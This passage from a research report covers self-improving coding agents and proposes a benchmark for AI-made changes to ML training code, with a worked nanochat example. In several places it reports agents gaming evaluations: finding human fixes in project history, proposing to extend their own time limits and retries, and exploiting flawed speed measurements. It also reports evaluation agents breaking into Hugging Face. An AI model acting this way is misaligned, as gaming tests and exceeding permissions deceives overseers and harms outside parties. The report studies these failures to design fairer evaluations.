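The Darwin and Huxley systems gained 27 to 28 points on Pro and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. Overfitting explains only part of this difference, because ELITE could not fit the Pro tasks and still gained far more on Pro (25.6 points) than on Verified (9.3). The original harness evidently had more faults that mattered on Pro. ELITE did 8 to 10 points better than the other two systems on Verified after scoring about the same on Pro, which is better evidence of overfitting than the gap between benchmarks. The size of the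 effect depends on the model. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, a second model, the Darwin and Huxley systems each gained 6 points on Verified and ELITE gained 8.7.

Ren and colleagues also used ELITE to improve mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, and its score on Verified rose from 70% to 78%. The initial 70% is surprisingly low, because Liu and Han measured 93 to 95% for the same model on a larger selection of Verified tasks. Harder tasks or a tighter limit on the agent's work might explain the difference. If the limit was tighter, some of the gain could come from overcoming it.

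Chance can mislead a search in a similar way. On Terminal-Bench, Fu and colleagues started with an agent that solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search. The highest-scoring new version solved 19, but over three runs on the full benchmark it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the original's 29.2%. The judge model chose a version that had solved 18 of the search tasks, and that version averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. The judge model's review of the code had identified that the top scorer's main new feature was switched off by default.

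### What faulty tests do to a search

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified on the assumption that all its tasks are solvable, but OpenAI later found faulty tests in about 16% of them. Such faults make any score less accurate, and when a search uses scores to guide changes to an agent, they also influence how the agent develops.

Suppose harness A solves 30 of 50 tasks properly. Harness B solves 28 properly and passes four more by finding the human fix in the project's history. The search over harnesses selects B because it has 32 passes, and the harnesses derived from B also look for the human fix.

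The Darwin Gödel Machine reads its failed attempts to decide what to build next, so if an overly strict test rejects a correct patch, the system could try to repair something that already works. If tests check too little, a harness that spends time verifying its patches scores no higher for it.

An agent that edits its own code may also try to edit its test conditions. Fu and colleagues saw proposed changes that extended time limits or allowed more retries. They blocked these by restricting which files the agent could change.

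### Does the improved agent make better improvements?

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at rewriting itself, since rewriting is a coding task. To test this, they ran a version of the search in which the original agent wrote every change. The full system, in which new agents modify themselves, did better. This supports their assumption, although both versions were judged by coding benchmarks.

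In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured research ability more directly. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that optimises code for machine learning, combinatorial problems and harness design. It keeps a new version only if that version's solutions score higher on hidden data than those of the best version so far. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent developed over two years by engineers at the company Weco AI scored 0.749.

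The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four other benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. It also exploited flawed speed measurements less often than the agent the search started with, in 32% of 38 cases compared with 55%. One of its changes repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The repair was legitimate, but any points it added do not reflect better research.

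Weco's human-designed agent wrote all 99 rewrites, each starting from the most recently accepted version. Because the accepted versions had done none of the rewriting, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test, in which the version from step 47 took over that job. The step 47 agent and the human-designed agent began with the same code to improve, and both made three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the step 47 agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one.

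Srikanth and colleagues consider this inconclusive because three runs per agent are too few. If final scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.005 would take about 63 runs per agent. At the pace of the main search, a 50-step run takes about four days.

The choice of opponent also limits the test. The human-designed agent was much stronger than the simple one AIDE² started with, so a tie could still mean that the rewrites had made AIDE²'s agent far better at making improvements. Giving the original agent the same job would show whether they had.

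### Why the model stays the same

All these searches change the harness and leave the model's weights alone. A better harness can stop long outputs from being cut off, keep background programs running or make the model check its work. This lets the model use more of the ability it already has. If developers train a new model in the usual way, the better harness doesn't affect its weights, although the new model may run in that harness.

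Early changes also tend to fix the easiest faults. In one RSIGym run, Claude Opus 5 raised a fixed model's score on Terminal-Bench from 30% to 41% by improving an existing harness, and most of the gain came from the first rewrite. In an ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first accepted change raised the score on Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5 points. The first change removed 54% of the failures and the next four removed 27% of the remainder, so progress slowed even relative to the number of failures left.

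Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, without proof, that a fixed model sets an ultimate ceiling on improvement, but they argue that gains need not shrink steadily on the way there. An agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, which would let it check kinds of patches it couldn't check before. They propose adding tools to a harness one at a time, with the model fixed, and measuring both the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. Nobody has yet run this experiment.

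Existing records of coding work cannot settle the question. In 401 development sessions with AI, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that successive commits changed less and less code. They found the same decline in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, so the decline may be unrelated to any limit in the model.

The gains would reach the model only if the improved agent produced training data or training code for the next model. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this for future work because training a new model is expensive.

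## What would a benchmark for modifying open-source machine-learning codebases need to measure?

A benchmark for changes to training code would need to measure more than a small model's loss, because a change that lowers it can still be useless. The change may double the training time, break another part of the repository or stop helping once the model is larger. Some of the requirements come from published work, and others are inferences from faults in earlier benchmarks.

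### Model quality, speed and cost

The benchmark should mainly measure how good a model the new code produces with the same computing power as the old code. Chi and colleagues state this requirement for AI4AI-Bench, but its Sokoban baseline stopped long before the time limit. This suggests that organisers should also extend the original training to the time limit.

Losses from different repositories are hard to compare, but a compute multiplier avoids this problem. It is the compute the original code would need to match the new code's result, divided by the compute the new code used. If the new code reaches a certain loss in 10 GPU-hours and the original takes 12, the multiplier is 1.2.

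*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes compute multipliers among the indicators needed to measure AI's contribution to its own development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related metric, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Both proposals concern the progress of companies or the whole field, so using them to score a single code change is an extrapolation.

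The multiplier excludes the cost of finding the change. In July, METR (2026) proposed including this cost through the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same gain. Agents' gains tend to level off sooner than experts' gains, so hiring an expert is cheaper above the horizon.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It rounded this to $2,500 and called the figure very rough. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds, and their horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. A horizon of $3,000 means the agent gained as much as a person would be expected to gain with $3,000 of work, which is 3,000/2,500 = 1.2%, or about one second.

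Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most of these runs, so a benchmark that counted only the price of using the model would miss most of the expense. The horizon stops being useful once agents outperform people at every budget, because the cost curves for agents and people then never cross.

### Working code that maintainers can use

A faster training program is of little use if the rest of the repository no longer works. One possible check for training repositories, inferred from SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests, is to run all the project's existing tests on the new code.

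In XStack, Cai and colleagues also check that the trained weights a translated program produces load into the original PyTorch model. Two of the 46 results that had passed every other check failed this one. A benchmark of training changes could require that the repository's own programs for evaluating and using a model still run on the new one. It could not require identical weight names, because an agent may have good reasons to change the model's layers.

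The benchmark would need to judge separately whether maintainers would accept the change. METR reports that the speedrun's maintainer judged only about 70% of the contributions from the best-performing models it tested to be mergeable. The rules of nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a ranking of changes to a small open program for training a chatbot, weigh a gain against the extra code it requires. A change that adds 500 lines for a 0.5% gain might therefore be correct but not worth merging.

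Reviewers could also record whether they understand why a change works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that none of the automation metrics from Anthropic and OpenAI covers how well staff understand the work. The suggestion to ask benchmark reviewers about this is an inference from that gap.

### Larger models and other data

Testing at the scale of the leading models would be far too expensive for an open benchmark. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars before they can accurately measure how a new pretraining method performs on a frontier model. An open benchmark therefore has to use smaller runs, but a gain on a small model can shrink, disappear or grow on a larger one.

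If gains shrink with scale, a result on a small model can greatly overstate the benefit for a large one. Suppose an optimizer saves 20% of the compute for a model with 100 million weights, and the saving halves with every tenfold increase in size. At 100 billion weights, only 20%/2³ = 2.5% would be left. There is little evidence on how often gains shrink. Wijaya's comparison of five-minute and two-hour runs shows that the best performer in short runs can differ from the best in longer ones, but not that gains usually shrink.

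Some evidence suggests the opposite. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at frontier scale. Over three years, efficiency would grow 3.4-fold at small scale and 15.6-fold at frontier scale.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

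capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the training compute. With T = 10, raising A from 10 to 20 leaves capability at 10 × 10 = 100. With T = 20, the same improvement doubles capability from 200 to 400. A benchmark that tested only at T = 10 would not detect this improvement.

Another explanation they offer for the pattern is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their computing power kept growing. With fixed compute, researchers might have found methods that make better use of small runs. An agent in a benchmark has fixed compute, so it may find improvements that help mainly at the size it can test.

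Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. A benchmark would therefore need to run each submission on at least two model sizes and let the agent experiment only with the smaller one. It would also need to train on a second kind of text, though this requirement is an inference from Wijaya's study, in which agents' changes worked differently on English and on molecules.

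### How much people helped

Chan and colleagues propose comparing AI systems alone, people alone and people working with AI on the same tasks, with set rules for what the person may do. Testing teams matters because most researchers use AI as an assistant. METR notes that people with AI help can do better than either alone but have sometimes done worse than people without it, so a team's results are hard to predict from those of the other two groups.

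Such trials are expensive, so most runs would test the AI system alone. Organisers could still log every human intervention and how long it took. This suggestion is an inference from OpenAI's finding that many of the longer tasks its agents completed had needed help. If an engineer spends six hours repairing an agent's environment, the cost of the result should include that labour, which comes to $900 at METR's hourly rate.

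### Conditions for a fair comparison

| Condition | Purpose | Source or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen repository | Every system starts from the same code | Chi and colleagues; Cai and colleagues |
| Clean rerun from source code | Leftover weights and files cannot affect the result | Chi and colleagues; Cai and colleagues |
| Held-out evaluator | The agent cannot choose changes by their final score | Chi and colleagues |
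| Separate data for the final score | Fitting the proxy metric brings no advantage | Inference from overlapping data in AI4AI-Bench |
| Original code as baseline | Only the agent's changes differ | Chi and colleagues |
| Human reference, where affordable | A gain can be judged against the effort a person would need | METR |
| Cheating rule published in advance | Nobody can choose the rule after seeing the results | Inference from METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol |
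| Fresh starting code | The agent has to find improvements itself | METR |
| No network access | The agent cannot look up answers or reach other computers | Inference |

Network isolation also protects outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Organisers can put the required software and data in the container beforehand.

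Fresh starting code is harder to provide. METR wants a version that other agents have not already improved, because they would have used up the easy gains. It also wants a version whose later improvements the model has not seen. These aims conflict because a recent version is more likely to include agents' work, while the model is more likely to have seen the improvements that followed an old one. In April, METR (2026) counted four recent contributions to the speedrun credited to AI agents. Developers may also have trained models on the speedrun itself, and METR could not find out whether OpenAI or Anthropic had.

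One way to manage this conflict is to update the starting code regularly and rerun older systems on the new version. This would cost more than keeping one version, but it would show whether a system's lead depends on memorization.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

An agent that tries many changes and keeps the best score can mistake random differences between training runs for progress. In METR's speedrun experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make the program faster, but when METR reran the models' final code, neither had improved on the baseline. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real gains, though smaller than their original scores indicated.

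The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain relative to the noise. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gain sought, each version of the code needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

runs. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ.

For the eight makemore runs by Cai and colleagues, with an average loss of 1.989 and a standard deviation of 0.017, the formula gives:

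| Improvement in makemore's loss | Relative to the spread | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (0.25%) | 0.3 times | 185 |
| 0.017 (0.9%) | Equal | 16 |
| 0.020 (1%) | 1.2 times | 12 |
| 0.0425 (2.1%) | 2.5 times | 3 |

Eight runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 95% range for the true standard deviation is about 0.011 to 0.035, so detecting a 1% improvement could take from 5 to about 50 runs of each version.

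The figure of three runs in the last row also holds only if organisers already know the spread. If they have to estimate it from the same six runs, their chance of detecting the gain falls from 80% to about 63%. Four runs of each version would bring it back above 80%.

Organisers can save money by running the original code many times and comparing every submission with those results. When a submission's gain equals the spread between runs, 40 baseline runs reduce the number of runs each submission needs from 16 to 10.

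Repeating the training shows only whether one change works. Organisers also have to let a system attempt the task several times from the beginning to find out how often it discovers a good change. AI4AI-Bench repeated neither the training nor the attempts.

### A complete task on nanochat

Karpathy's nanochat is a good example because it is small and open, and its costs are published. Its main leaderboard ranks training runs by how long they take to beat GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a group of 22 evaluations called CORE. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying he did this in 3.04 hours for about $73 on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, or about $24 an hour.

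CORE scores are noisy, so nanochat also requires contributors to report the loss on held-out text, in bits per byte. The example uses this loss as the score and CORE as an additional check.

| Setting | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Eight H100 GPUs at $24 an hour | Karpathy's figures |
| Full-size training run | 3.04 hours, $73 | Karpathy's figures |
| Small training run | 10 minutes, $4 | Assumed |
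| Agent's working time | 12 hours, $288 | Assumed |
| Agent's model use | $300 | Assumed |
| Spread between runs (σ) | 0.002 bits per byte | Assumed |
| Slope of loss against log compute (s) | 0.05 bits per byte | Assumed |

The agent receives a frozen copy of the repository without its later history. It may change the model's layers, the training loss, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, and the selection and order of the supplied text. It may not change the evaluation code or increase the number of weights by more than 10%, because a larger model would cost more to use. In 12 hours it can do at most 72 small training runs and check each one on a public validation text.

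The benchmark should keep the supplied text fixed, because an agent that could download a better dataset might gain more from that than from any change to the code. By March 2026, contributors had reduced nanochat's record to 2.02 hours, and the last large reduction came from switching to a different dataset.

The agent submits only source code. Organisers then train four small models on the usual text, four on a second kind of text and three full-size models, all with the same time limits as the original. They compare the losses on hidden text with those of the original code, which they have run 20 times for each small setting and six times at full size. The score is a compute multiplier:

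multiplier = e^((L_old − L_new)/s)

L_old and L_new are the average losses of the original and new code. The slope s is the fall in loss when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Organisers would measure s separately for each setting by training the original code for different lengths of time.

Suppose the new code lowers the small model's loss from 0.900 to 0.890. The multiplier is e^(0.010/0.05) = 1.22, so the original would have needed 22% more compute to match it. The standard error of the difference is 0.002 × √(1/4 + 1/20) = 0.0011, which gives a 95% range of 1.17 to 1.28. If the full-size loss falls only from 0.748 to 0.746, the multiplier is 1.04 with a range of 0.98 to 1.10. The change clearly helps the small model, but it may do nothing for the large one.

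The benchmark should report the full-size multiplier as its main result, with the two small ones next to it. A submission gets a multiplier of 1, meaning no gain, if it breaks existing tests, produces a model that nanochat's own programs cannot use, or cheats. Organisers would define cheating in advance as reading hidden data, altering the clock or evaluation, or using weights trained elsewhere. They would also publish results that exclude cheating attempts. A maintainer who does not know who wrote the code decides whether it could be merged, and the benchmark reports that decision separately.

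One attempt would cost about $990:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Agent's computing and model use | $588 |
| Eight small training runs | $32 |
| Three full-size training runs | $219 |
| One hour of maintainer review (assumed) | $150 |
| Total | $989 |

Five attempts by one system would cost about $4,900. The baseline runs would add a one-time cost of $598, plus the cost of the runs needed to measure the slopes. A human reference from three engineers, each with the same 12 hours and machine, would add $5,400 in wages at METR's rate and $864 in computing, before grading. A research group could afford this, but a benchmark of 20 such tasks would cost almost $100,000 per system. Organisers could save part of this by running the full-size test only for submissions that improve the small model, but they would miss changes that help only at scale.

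### From a task score to faster research

Suppose that the kind of work in the benchmark takes up 40% of research time and that agents make it ten times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole becomes

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1.56 times as fast

Even if agents did the tested work instantly, research would speed up only 1/0.6 = 1.67 times. Researchers could gain somewhat more by doing more of the work that agents had sped up, such as running extra experiments, but the other tasks would still limit them.

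The same limit applies to the algorithms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI helps to improve. Progress can speed up for a while, but then the other part accounts for almost all the remaining cost. Some parts also have a ceiling. For example, a GPU kernel that already uses half the hardware's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and expect them where results are easy to check. These parts of AI research are also the easiest to turn into benchmark tasks.

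A benchmark cannot supply the 40% in the example. Chan and colleagues write that benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer, but may not show how far away it is. They propose 14 metrics, most of which need information from inside companies. One would use time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their time, which would provide a figure like the 40%. Others cover how companies divide computing power among research activities, how much of their research spending goes to compute, and how often AI-written work is faulty. They recommend combining the metrics because none tracks automation perfectly.

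### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A one-time speed-up of 1.56 would not by itself lead to runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without more human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They analyse a loop in which research improves algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models add to research effort. The loop is self-sustaining if

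return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

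Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point for the comparison. This gives (ln 4)/16 = 0.087 per point. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the ECI score of Opus 4.8.

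The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on the first factor. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. With that figure, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 1/(2.1 × 6.5) = 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But the threshold would rise again if research effort is growing faster than threefold. It may be, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough and expect the effect of each ECI point to increase.

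Fast progress also doesn't prove that such a loop exists. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and progress can become self-amplifying before anyone notices it accelerating. The paper proposes measuring how strong the feedback is, how well improvements carry over to successor systems, how long a development cycle takes, and how quickly further progress becomes harder.

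An open benchmark could provide some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how well autonomous systems do on real problems in training language models, and how much progress each additional dollar buys when it is spent on agents, people or both. Running the nanochat task with budgets of $100, $300, $1,000 and $3,000 would show how agents' results on one small problem change with spending. Companies would have to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how much they spend on each research input and what share of technical advances AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey to help measure bottlenecks, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.
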